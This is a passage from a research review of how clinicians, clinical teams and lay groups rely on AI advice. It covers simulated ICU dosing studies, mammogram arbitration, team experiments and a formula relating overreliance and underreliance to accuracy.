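| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

People followed a unanimous panel much more often than a divided one, whether it was right or wrong. This was partly reasonable, because the advisers were more accurate when they all agreed. Some participants wrote that they had treated the majority as a sign of the right answer, while others had felt pressure to go along with it. The quiz teams in the earlier tournaments were also most likely to give up a right answer when both their AI systems agreed on a wrong one.

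Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views, because a single dissenting adviser made people less likely to follow the rest. With three advisers, people who saw a dissenting view kept more of their right answers but also corrected fewer of their wrong ones. With five, one dissenter reduced switching to the majority from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task, but did not clearly help people keep their right answers on any task. In the reoffending cases where people had first disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy was 37% with one dissenter and 67% with a unanimous panel. The researchers did not control when the advisers disagreed, so the cases with a dissenter may also have been harder.

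When five advisers split 3–2, people became less confident and their answers did not clearly improve. Tsuchiya and Baba think such splits confused people, which could explain why five advisers were no better than three. Another possible reason is that the advisers made many of the same mistakes. If advisers who are right 70% of the time made independent errors, a majority would be right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. But all the advisers on a task were variants of one model trained on the same 500 cases, so adding the fourth and fifth probably improved the majority's accuracy by much less than that.

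## What happens when clinical teams work with AI?

No published study appears to have compared clinical teams with clinicians working alone on the same deliberately wrong AI advice, so it is unknown whether teams catch more of it. In a simulated intensive care ward, physicians refused most of the dangerous doses an AI recommended, but each of them decided alone. Pairs of mammogram readers, who decided together, overruled about three quarters of an AI's false alarms, but also about three quarters of its early warnings of cancer. The studies of whole teams treating simulated patients included no deliberately wrong advice.

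### Roles, rank and knowledge

In most of the experiments with lay groups, every member had the same information and an equal say. In clinical teams, what people know and how much say they have depend on their role. On an intensive care ward, a physician prescribes a drug, and a nurse gives it and watches how the patient responds. The person who notices that AI advice is wrong may therefore lack the authority to reject it. In Nevada, Adam Hart could refuse to start the fluids, but the patient got a different treatment only after a physician intervened.

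Transactive memory is a group's shared system for storing and retrieving knowledge spread across its members. It depends on people knowing who knows what, and asking that person at the right moment. For example, a physician who does not know how a patient reacted to the last dose can ask the nurse who was there. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, point out that groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. This matters for overreliance because only one member may have noticed the fact that contradicts the AI.

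An AI system gives a clinical team another source of knowledge, but one that is hard to question. In *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, Shaikh and Eppich (2026) argue that a team's transactive memory has to include what information the AI has and when to trust its output. For instance, if a sepsis system does not process nurses' notes, the team needs to know that its advice won't reflect any warnings in them.

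Clinical teams have two main safeguards against a colleague's mistakes, speaking up and escalation, and both could also guard against an AI's mistakes. Speaking up means questioning or contradicting what the team is saying or doing, but people often stay silent because they doubt their own knowledge, fear embarrassment or don't want to cause conflict. Escalation means asking someone more senior for an opinion. Both take time, and a team may have only seconds during a cardiac arrest.

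### Dangerous doses on a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians would stop an AI from harming a patient. In London, 38 intensive care physicians each treated six simulated patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by one of the researchers. For each patient, the physician prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise the doses or ask for a senior opinion. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

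The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Each physician received six, four safe and two unsafe, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe cases.

| Response | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the AI | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Stopped the AI or asked for an opinion | 92% | Not reported |

The 92% figure is based on the assumption that a senior colleague would have rejected the unsafe dose. This seems likely, but senior physicians in the study did not stop every unsafe dose.

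Physicians asked for help more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice, which suggests that escalation is a useful safeguard, but those who missed the danger were not especially likely to ask. The percentages imply that physicians let the unsafe dose go ahead in 13 of the 76 cases and had asked for help in 7 of those 13 (54%), about the same rate as in unsafe cases overall (57%). Physicians in the simulation could also ask without having to wait for a senior colleague or wake one up. Junior physicians asked for an opinion 70% of the time and seniors 28%, and a busy ward might not be able to meet that demand.

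In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the AI. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept their decision. The other two, both juniors, had stopped the unsafe recommendation but now accepted it. The paper's abstract describes this 5% as physicians who changed their dose, but the nurse was challenging the decision to stop or accept the recommendation.

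This result shows that a colleague can occasionally persuade a physician to accept dangerous advice. It provides little evidence on whether speaking up works as a safeguard, because the nurse followed a script and had no information that the physician lacked. A real nurse who objects has usually noticed something about the patient. The nurse was also a stranger with no authority over the physician, and a consultant making the same argument might have persuaded more people.

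Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for half of the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. They did not look clearly more often at the explanations on the screen, which included the most influential patient data and the predicted effect on mortality. They also did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient more often. Festor and colleagues conclude that explanations may not protect people from unsafe advice. But a physician who sees an obviously extreme dose can reject it without reading why the AI recommended it, so the explanations had little chance to help.

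Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have inflated the 83% of recommendations that physicians stopped by choosing extreme doses that most clinicians would consider inappropriate. The physicians had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients. In Sivaraman and colleagues' written sepsis cases, where the poor advice was less extreme, there was no clear evidence that it influenced physicians less than good advice did.

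A physician can stop the AI from giving a dangerous dose and still be influenced by it to prescribe more than they first intended. Physicians changed their own prescription in 46% of all cases after seeing the AI's recommendation. How far they moved towards the AI's dose (their "weight of advice") did not clearly differ between safe and unsafe advice. In at least one of the scenarios where unsafe advice shifted the doses, the shift came mainly from physicians who also asked for help, so a senior colleague might have corrected it.

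### Consulting the machine, contradicting a colleague

Bienefeld and colleagues observed complete teams, whereas the physicians in London had no real colleagues in the room. Their study did not test how teams handled bad advice, however. At a Swiss teaching hospital, 180 intensive care physicians and nurses formed 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose and treat a simulated patient with a heart attack, septic shock or a collapsed lung after an accident. The AI was a ventilator that continuously adjusts its own settings to the patient's breathing and blood gases. Everyone had worked with the ventilator for at least six months, but the members of each team had not worked in a team together before.

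A trained observer coded five kinds of behaviour from video, including consulting the ventilator, asking a colleague for information, proposing a new hypothesis about the diagnosis, and speaking up. Intensive care specialists separately scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist of 29 to 34 items. The researchers split the teams at the median score into 22 higher-performing and 23 lower-performing teams.

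The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they showed any of the five behaviours. Higher-performing teams consulted the ventilator about 16 times per 20 minutes and lower-performing teams about 19 times. Both spoke up roughly five times. The researchers therefore looked at the order of events using lag sequential analysis, which compares how often one behaviour directly follows another with how often that would happen by chance.

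Suppose, with invented numbers, that people consult the ventilator 200 times and that speaking up makes up 7% of all coded behaviour. By chance, speaking up would come next about 14 times. If it comes next 26 times, a simplified version of the calculation gives

z = (26 − 14) / √(200 × 0.07 × 0.93) ≈ 3.3

A z-value above 1.96 means that the second behaviour follows the first more often than chance would easily explain, and one below −1.96 means that it follows less often. These are the study's results:

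| First behaviour | Next behaviour | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator | New hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the ventilator | Speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague | New hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague | Speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the higher-performing teams, members who had just consulted the ventilator were especially likely to propose a new diagnosis or contradict someone. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to voice a doubt when the evidence comes from a machine, because they are less afraid of being blamed. They also warn that people who rely on this protection may stop voicing concerns that are purely their own.

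The researchers did not directly test whether the two groups of teams differed. A rough test is to divide the difference between the z-values by √2, assuming they are independent. This gives about 3.0 for speaking up, a clear difference, but only 1.0 for new hypotheses. The 3.0 is probably too high, because the analysis treats 9,850 events from 45 teams as unrelated, and a few talkative teams could account for much of the pattern.

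The values for asking a colleague may be negative because one question often leads straight to another, leaving fewer chances for a hypothesis or an objection to come next. The method counts only the very next event, so it would miss a doubt voiced two steps later. The negative values therefore do not necessarily mean that colleagues discourage new ideas.

The study is also correlational. Consulting the ventilator before speaking up may improve a team's care, but more skilled clinicians may simply be better at both reading ventilator data and treating patients.

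In the paper's example of speaking up, a team member rejects a colleague's diagnosis by pointing to the breathing pattern on the ventilator's display. The main difficulty in applying this example to overreliance is that the ventilator never recommended a diagnosis. The team member used the machine's data to challenge a person, whereas catching wrong AI advice requires someone to challenge the machine. If the display had been misleading, the same confidence might have helped a mistake spread through the team.

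### Teams with a chatbot

*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Finland in which 41 final-year medical students, in eight existing teams, worked through 18 trauma scenarios with mannequins and simple models. Four teams could consult ChatGPT-4o mini on a laptop whenever they liked, but the researchers gave them no advice on how to use it. The other four teams had no AI.

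A facilitator rated each team's collaboration from 1 to 5. The four teams without AI all scored 5, and the four with it scored 3, 3, 4 and 5. The difference could be due to chance (P = .08), though a trial this small can detect only very large effects. The facilitators wrote that students with the chatbot often turned to the laptop or read the chatbot's answers in silence, and left decisions to it without enough discussion or checking.

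The facilitators knew which teams had the chatbot, and their scale had not undergone formal validation. It also rewarded talking, so a team that read from a screen would score lower even if it read carefully and reached the right answer. The results for accuracy are therefore more useful. The two sets of teams differed on only four of the 18 scenarios:

| Task | Teams right without AI | Teams right with AI |
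|---|---|---|
| List the structures in each compartment of the lower leg | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Describe how to fix a broken shin bone with a nail | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Rank the common complications of that operation | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Say when to open the chest after inserting a drain | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Across all scenarios, teams without AI gave 67 right answers out of 72 and teams with AI gave 60, a difference that was also not statistically significant (P = .06). All four teams with the chatbot failed the same three tasks and got everything else right, while results varied more among teams without it. One explanation is that the chatbot gave every team the same wrong answers on those tasks. If so, adding more teams, or more people using the same system, would not have exposed the errors. However, the researchers did not record the students' questions or the chatbot's replies, so they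 cannot confirm that it was wrong on those tasks or that the students followed it.

The students reported inaccuracies in the chatbot's answers, which the researchers think were worse because all the teams wrote to it in Finnish. The model was also small and far weaker than those available in late 2026. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes on these questions, but that would not necessarily restore the discussion, and students who receive better answers may have even less reason to check them.

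In Monzani, Barra and colleagues' *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (2026), 12 experienced specialists in childhood diabetes each led a team treating a simulated child with ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A chatbot based on GPT-4, with the latest treatment guidelines and a calculator, was available throughout. The specialists rated it as novel (+1.4 on a scale from −3 to +3) but inefficient (−1.2) and undependable (−1.1).

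In interviews afterwards, participants said that verifying the chatbot's advice took a lot of effort. It could state the guidelines correctly, but someone had to enter precise, up-to-date measurements, and the team had to filter and check its wordy replies when they were busiest. It could not determine whether a surprising blood result reflected the patient's condition or a damaged sample. Monzani and colleagues argue that a team able to collect and verify all this information probably already knows how to treat the child.

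The paper concludes that the chatbot increased cognitive effort, but its evidence is the specialists' own accounts. It reports no group that worked without the chatbot, no comparison of treatment quality and no test of whether the specialists would notice planted errors. The specialists had also helped to write Italy's guidelines on the condition, so they had less to gain from the chatbot than almost anyone else. A team of junior doctors might have found it more useful, but would have been less able to notice its mistakes.

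### Prompts for each role

Decision support does not have to draw team members' attention away from each other. In *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system on teamwork*, Cheng, Manzano and colleagues (2026) studied a system designed for the separate roles in a resuscitation team. One nurse records events on a tablet. The team leader and the nurse who prepares the drugs wear headsets that show the next steps for their own roles, and a large wall screen shows everyone the current state of the resuscitation. The system follows a published treatment algorithm, so it is closer to an automated checklist than to an AI that generates its own advice.

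Eighteen teams in Canada and Switzerland treated a simulated child in cardiac arrest, half using this system and half using a standard pocket card. Each team had three clinicians, and actors played the other roles. Team leaders with the system rated their workload 15 points lower on a 100-point scale than leaders with the card, and the nurses who kept the record also reported a lower workload. Teams with the system scored 39.2 out of 54 for teamwork, compared with 35.8 for the others. The raters could see which teams had the system.

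*Augmented Reality–Guided Decision Support in Simulated Pediatric Cardiac Arrest* (Siebert, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how well the same teams treated the patient. Teams with the system gave the first dose of adrenaline after 97 seconds on average, compared with 114 seconds for teams with the pocket card, but this difference could be due to chance. They timed later doses better, with only 2 of 19 intervals between doses falling outside the recommended three to five minutes, compared with 9 of 21 for the pocket-card teams. They timed electric shocks less regularly, if anything, but this difference could also be due to chance.

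The contrast with the two chatbot studies suggests that the design of the tool matters. With a chatbot, one person types and reads the replies, whereas this system sent each member short prompts and gave the team a shared picture of the situation. But the studies also differ in many other ways, including the participants' experience and the medical task, so design is only a tentative explanation.

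The system's strengths could also make an error harder to catch. The prompts depend on what one nurse enters on the tablet, so a wrong entry could affect the leader's headset, the drug nurse's headset and the wall screen at once. Team members who compared their displays would find that the displays matched. The researchers did not test whether this happens, and a higher teamwork score would not show it. Shaikh and Eppich note that the scale used here, like other established measures of clinical teamwork, does not capture how well a team decides whether to override an AI.

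### Two readers and an AI

Wrong advice is easier to identify in breast screening, because researchers can wait to see who develops cancer. In Britain, two people read each mammogram. If they disagree, or at some centres if either wants to recall the woman for more tests, the case goes to arbitration for a final decision. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google and had pairs of readers arbitrate the disputed cases. The women had been screened years earlier, so the decisions did not affect their care.

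The study covered 45,602 women, and 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases in total, with and without AI as the second reader. Final decisions with the AI were about as accurate as those with two human readers. Using the AI nearly halved the number of initial human readings but increased the number of cases needing arbitration by 53%.

The AI wrongly recommended recalling 3,124 women whose cases went to arbitration. The pairs overruled it in 2,307 of these cases, or 74%, and accepted its recommendation in the other 26%. In some of the cases where they accepted it, the first human reader had also wanted to recall the woman, so the AI was not the only influence.

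The pairs also overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman did have cancer. Only 13 of these were among the 352 cancers found at the original screening. Doctors found the other 80 later, either before the next screening or at it, about three years after the first. The paper's percentages imply that the AI had flagged roughly 105 of these later-found cancers, so the pairs dismissed about 76% of the early warnings. They had dismissed 74% of the false alarms, so they hardly distinguished between right and wrong advice on these difficult cases.

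The readers had some reason to overrule the AI, which had often flagged a cancer case but marked the wrong places. In 84 overruled cancers whose location was known, it had marked only wrong places in 36, only the cancer in 24, and both in the other 24. The readers could also compare many of the images with earlier mammograms, which the AI could not use. A suspicious area that has not changed for three years is usually less worrying, so these comparisons may have led them to reject some correct warnings.

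In the study by Warren and colleagues, pairs of readers made joint decisions, as a real team would, and the errors came from the AI itself rather than being planted by the researchers. But no one arbitrated alone, so the study cannot show whether a second arbitrator improved the decisions. A pair may have rejected a false alarm because one reader convinced the other, or because both would have rejected it anyway.

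Consensus discussions about real patients show a similar reluctance to act on an AI's warning. In a prospective Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists discussed every mammogram that a human reader or the AI had flagged. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the figures:

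| Who flagged the mammogram | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |

Out of 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, the discussions would therefore lead to 46 recalls and find about 10 cancers. Out of 1,000 flagged by only one radiologist, they would lead to 142 recalls and find about 5. The radiologists seem to have required stronger evidence to act on the AI's flags than on a radiologist's. Whether this was a mistake depends on how many of the women they did not recall had cancer, which the researchers could not know until follow-up was complete.

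*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. Four radiologists acted as second readers for mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each mammogram already had marks from a first reader, either a radiologist or an AI, and the second reader knew which for half of the cases.

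After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. Radiologists may scrutinise AI more closely, but the AI's errors may also have been easier to spot. Many of its false alarms involved calcium deposits, and second readers corrected 63% of those involving large, harmless deposits but only 21% of those involving harmless masses.

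Sossavi and colleagues have better evidence on the effect of knowing the source, because they randomised whether second readers knew it. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who or what had made the first reading, and in 13.6% when they did not. These are shares of all cases, including those with nothing to correct. Counting each breast separately, the second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings, or 48%, and accepted the rest. They also dismissed 13 correct cancer warnings from AI, but no correct warnings from a human reader.

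Only one person at a time worked with the AI in this experiment, and the second reader could not ask a human first reader why they had marked a spot. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how radiologists treat the two sources than of what a team would decide.

### Tumour boards

In many hospitals, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists meet to plan each cancer patient's treatment. These meetings, called tumour boards or multidisciplinary team conferences, should be a good place to catch wrong AI advice, because they combine different kinds of expertise and are usually less urgent than a resuscitation. But researchers have mostly studied whether AI is useful in these meetings, rather than whether teams catch its mistakes.

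*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* describes a test at a working tumour board, whose members rated treatment recommendations from two locally run language models. Preparing a case and running both models took about 15 minutes, and the models could also point out inconsistent or missing information in the case files. The specialists rated some recommendations similarly but disagreed on others. Such disagreement would make it hard to count how often a board accepts wrong advice.

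In *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, teams from several hospitals used a prediction model in simulated conferences. The teams moved some patients to a different risk group, but the overall distribution across groups did not clearly change. Participants generally trusted the model and expected it to make decisions more consistent. That consistency helps when the model is right, but several hospitals could make the same mistake when it is wrong.

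A 2026 review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reports a larger effect. After breast cancer teams began using a system called OncoDoc2, the share of their decisions that followed clinical guidelines rose from 79.2% to 93.4%. This is probably an improvement for most patients, but the measure does not distinguish appropriate reliance from overreliance. If a system always recommends the guideline treatment, a team that accepts every recommendation will score 100%, even if the guideline is unsuitable for some patients.

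### What a direct comparison would need

The London simulation included planted errors but no real teams. The British screening study had real pairs and known errors, but nobody decided alone. Mastrianni and colleagues also planted errors, but they tested their trauma display on individual clinicians, although teams normally provide trauma care. Combining known errors, real teams and clinicians deciding alone in one experiment would be difficult, mainly because it would need many clinicians.

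For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates *p* and *q*, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly this many cases of wrong advice in each group:

n = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

If individual physicians stop 83% of unsafe recommendations, as in London, and teams would stop 92%, a study would need about 210 unsafe recommendations per group to detect the difference. With two per session, that means 105 teams of four, or 420 clinicians, plus another 105 working alone. The true number would be somewhat higher, because two decisions by the same team are not fully independent.

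Subtler errors would make the experiment more realistic and more feasible. If individuals caught 50% of the errors and teams caught 70%, about 90 cases per group would be enough, which means 45 teams. Bienefeld and colleagues recruited 45 teams by running their study during the hospital's annual simulation training.

A study of breast screening would be cheaper. Researchers already know which women in the British study developed cancer, so they could ask some readers to arbitrate the same cases alone and compare their decisions with those of the pairs. This would show whether a second arbitrator helps to separate the AI's false alarms from its early warnings, but not whether a junior nurse would contradict a consultant in an emergency.

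## When does more scrutiny of AI advice improve results?

People who examine AI advice more critically accept fewer of its mistakes, but they also tend to reject more of its correct recommendations. Extra scrutiny improves accuracy only if it prevents more errors than it causes, which is harder as the AI becomes more accurate. Most of the evidence comes from studies of individuals, including clinicians. One experiment allows a comparison with lay groups, but there is almost no evidence on clinical teams.

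### The accuracy of a decision made with advice

Suppose an AI is right on a share *q* of yes-or-no cases. People reject its advice on a share *u* of the cases where it is right (underreliance) and accept it on a share *o* of the cases where it is wrong (overreliance). They can reach the right answer by accepting right advice, which happens in *q*(1 − *u*) of all cases, or by rejecting wrong advice, which happens in (1 − *q*)(1 − *o*). Their accuracy is therefore

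A = *q*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *o*)

If a question has more than two possible answers, someone who rejects wrong advice may pick another wrong answer, so the formula gives the highest accuracy they could reach.

In the reoffending experiment by Chiang and colleagues, COMPAS was right about 56.7% of the defendants. Individuals had an underreliance of 37% and an overreliance of 53%, while groups had 24% and 68%. The formula gives

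individuals: 0.567 × 0.63 + 0.433 × 0.47 ≈ 56%

groups: 0.567 × 0.76 + 0.433 × 0.32 ≈ 57%

The observed figures, 55.3% and 57.8%, differ slightly from the formula's results, partly because each person or group judged only six of the 30 defendants. In 100 such cases, groups would accept about 7.4 more correct predictions and 6.5 more wrong ones than individuals, a net gain of less than one correct decision.

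The groups followed COMPAS more often, but not more selectively. Individuals accepted right predictions 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and groups only 8 points more often. Whether this heavier reliance helps depends on how good the AI is. Groups come out ahead when

*q* × (0.37 − 0.24) > (1 − *q*) × (0.68 − 0.53)

which is true when *q* is above about 0.54. COMPAS was just above that point. The next table shows what would happen with a much better AI if people kept the same habits.

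| AI accuracy | Individuals | Groups | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.7% | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| 90% | 61% | 72% | 90% |

With the better AI, the groups' heavier reliance becomes a large advantage, but both individuals and groups do far worse than the AI alone. To beat it, people have to correct more mistakes than they introduce:

(1 − *q*)(1 − *o*) > *qu*

Individuals in the experiment rejected 47% of the wrong predictions. If they did the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would correct 4.7 cases in every 100. They would then do worse than the AI if they rejected more than about 5% of its correct advice. Even someone who caught every mistake could reject at most 11% of the correct advice before doing worse than the AI.

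Schoeffer and colleagues show mathematically that if an AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who rejects more than 20% of its advice must do worse than the AI alone, because fewer than half of those rejections can be correct. They also show that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong will not, on average, beat an AI that is better than chance, and that they become less accurate the less they follow it. A warning that made these people more sceptical would therefore make their decisions worse.

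They would do best to accept all of the AI's advice, which makes their accuracy equal to the AI's. Raees and Papangelis point out that this can raise performance but isn't appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying with the system. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* considers cases in which the AI is more accurate than unaided people. If always following the AI already improves results, there is little reason to involve a person unless ethics or the law requires one.

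### Reliance changes with the AI

The 61% and 72% in the table are unlikely to occur in practice, because people would notice that the AI was usually right. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues (2024) in which people quickly came to overrely on highly accurate automation, but underrelied on less reliable automation. Suppose that people using the 90% AI came to reject only 5% of its right advice and accept 80% of its wrong advice. Their accuracy would be

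0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 87.5%

Overreliance would have risen from 53% to 80%, but accuracy would be 26 points higher than if individuals had kept their old habits. A researcher who measured only overreliance would conclude that people had become worse at using the AI.

Other changes could increase or reduce overreliance. A better AI may make only the mistakes that are hardest to spot. But a task on which an AI can reach 90% accuracy probably also has clearer evidence than forecasting reoffending does, so the advice would be easier for people to check.

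Attempts to increase scrutiny usually change the rates of both overreliance (accepting wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting right advice). In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. An AI that is right 90% of the time gives nine pieces of right advice for every wrong one, so a one-point rise in underreliance cancels a nine-point fall in overreliance. In the same experiment, an AI that offered analysis instead of a recommendation reduced both kinds of error, but only when the AI performed badly.

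### Checking only the uncertain cases

An AI's accuracy also varies from case to case, so people can concentrate on the advice most likely to be wrong. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this with lay people working alone. In the first stage, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw the probability that GPT-4o assigned to each statement being true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true.

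Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). But how they compared with the AI varied greatly with the probability it gave. They were right 62% of the time when that probability was 50%, but would have done better to follow the AI when it was below 33% or above 69%.

Participants saved effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. However, they still overruled it too often, mainly because they were overconfident in what they knew or had found themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

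Agarwal and colleagues then tested five ways of dividing the work between people and the AI. The most accurate was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest, along with the AI's probabilities. Hiding those probabilities made no clear difference to accuracy, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing whether the AI or a person handled each case.

This arrangement depends on how well the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers could check that against thousands of statements with known answers, but a hospital may have few confirmed diagnoses from its own patients. Nobody would review the AI's confident mistakes, and some of these could be far more serious in medicine than in the study.

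### When some errors do more harm

The formula treats all errors as equal, but accepting wrong advice may do more harm than rejecting right advice. With COMPAS, groups rejected right advice 7.4 fewer times per 100 cases than individuals did, and accepted wrong advice 6.5 more times. Their heavier reliance would therefore do more harm than good if accepting wrong advice were more than about 1.1 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. With the 90%-accurate AI, groups would reject right advice 11.7 fewer times and accept wrong advice 1.5 more times, so accepting wrong advice would have to be almost eight times as harmful for their heavier reliance to do net harm.

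In medicine, the harm depends more on what happens to the patient than on whether the doctor followed the AI. A doctor who rejects a correct alarm (underreliance) and one who accepts a false all-clear (overreliance) both miss the disease. Hospitals therefore need to know how often underreliance and overreliance each occur with alarms and with all-clears.

Overall accuracy can be misleading, as a hypothetical screening programme shows. Among 1,000 women, 10 have cancer. The AI correctly flags 8 of them and raises 48 false alarms. Human readers dismiss three quarters of the correct alarms and three quarters of the false ones, and never overrule an all-clear. Their review raises overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but reduces the number of cancers caught from 8 to 2.

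| | AI alone | After readers review the alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 48 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 98% |

The readers cannot tell a true alarm from a false one, but they raise accuracy by three points by dismissing alarms, because false alarms are much more common. They avoid 36 unnecessary recalls but miss six cancers that the AI had found, which is an improvement only if a missed cancer is less than six times as harmful as an unnecessary recall. The pairs of readers in the British screening study also dismissed about three quarters of both the true and the false alarms that went to arbitration without an earlier diagnosis.

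Wrong advice can also harm some people more than others. In the reoffending experiment, COMPAS wrongly predicted that 44.4% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend would do so, compared with 11.1% of the White defendants, a gap of 33.3 points. The gap was 12 points when groups made the predictions and 19 points when individuals did, though the difference between groups and individuals could be due to chance.

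### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of earlier experiments. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. It reports results in Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in standard deviations to make tasks with different scoring systems comparable.

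| Performance of people with AI | Average difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Compared with people or AI alone, whichever was better | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| The same comparison, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
| The same comparison, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but when the AI was better at the task than they were, letting them make the final decision tended to produce worse results than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They point to experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People identified 81% of bird images correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. They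 correctly classified only 55% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake on their own and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%.

If people and AI made independent errors, at least one would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People therefore came close to the best possible result with birds, but missed most of the potential benefit with reviews. This fits the formula, because someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which advice to reject.

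Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a clear difference on average. The results predate the much stronger systems of 2026. If the pattern still holds, human review will now lower accuracy on more tasks, because the AI is better than its reviewers at more tasks.

Results from health care are broadly similar. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the combination outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that clinicians with a language model did not always do better than the model alone. Notes written with AI were higher quality, but factual errors remained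 common, at about 26% to 36%.

Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. This doesn't show that asking clinicians to answer first makes results worse, because a hand-off can begin with either the clinician or the AI, and the studies may have differed in other ways. Everett and colleagues randomized the order in their trial. Doctors who saw the AI's diagnoses first scored slightly higher overall, but the difference could have been due to chance.

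AI may be worth using to save time, even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Qian cites a randomised study by Guido and colleagues in which people working with AI screened cancer patients for clinical trials as accurately as people reading the records manually, but much faster. However, Wang and colleagues found no clear overall difference in time across the three studies that measured it.

### When rejecting good advice costs more

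*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) directly compares the harm from relying too little on AI with the harm from relying too much. The 125 participants, from 10 countries, were radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees. Working individually, they examined head scans from 50 patients for bleeding inside the skull. Each participant saw every case in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with both an AI prediction and marks on the image.

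Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice. They tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain, which is when a second opinion should be most useful. The marks reduced underreliance and improved performance, especially in difficult cases with bleeding, but did not save time.

Underreliance, or rejecting correct advice, can cause more errors than overreliance even when people accept most of the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 scans. A doctor who rejects 10% of the right advice gets 9 cases wrong, while one who accepts 80% of the wrong advice gets 8 wrong. The second doctor is slightly more accurate if they make no other errors. A less accurate AI could reverse the result, so the study does not show that underreliance is generally the bigger problem.

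### From short experiments to everyday work

Most studies of AI in health care measure how well people perform a task over a short period. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published from 2015 to 2025, found that few looked at outcomes for patients or the health system. These short-term results may not predict what happens after clinicians have used an AI for months.

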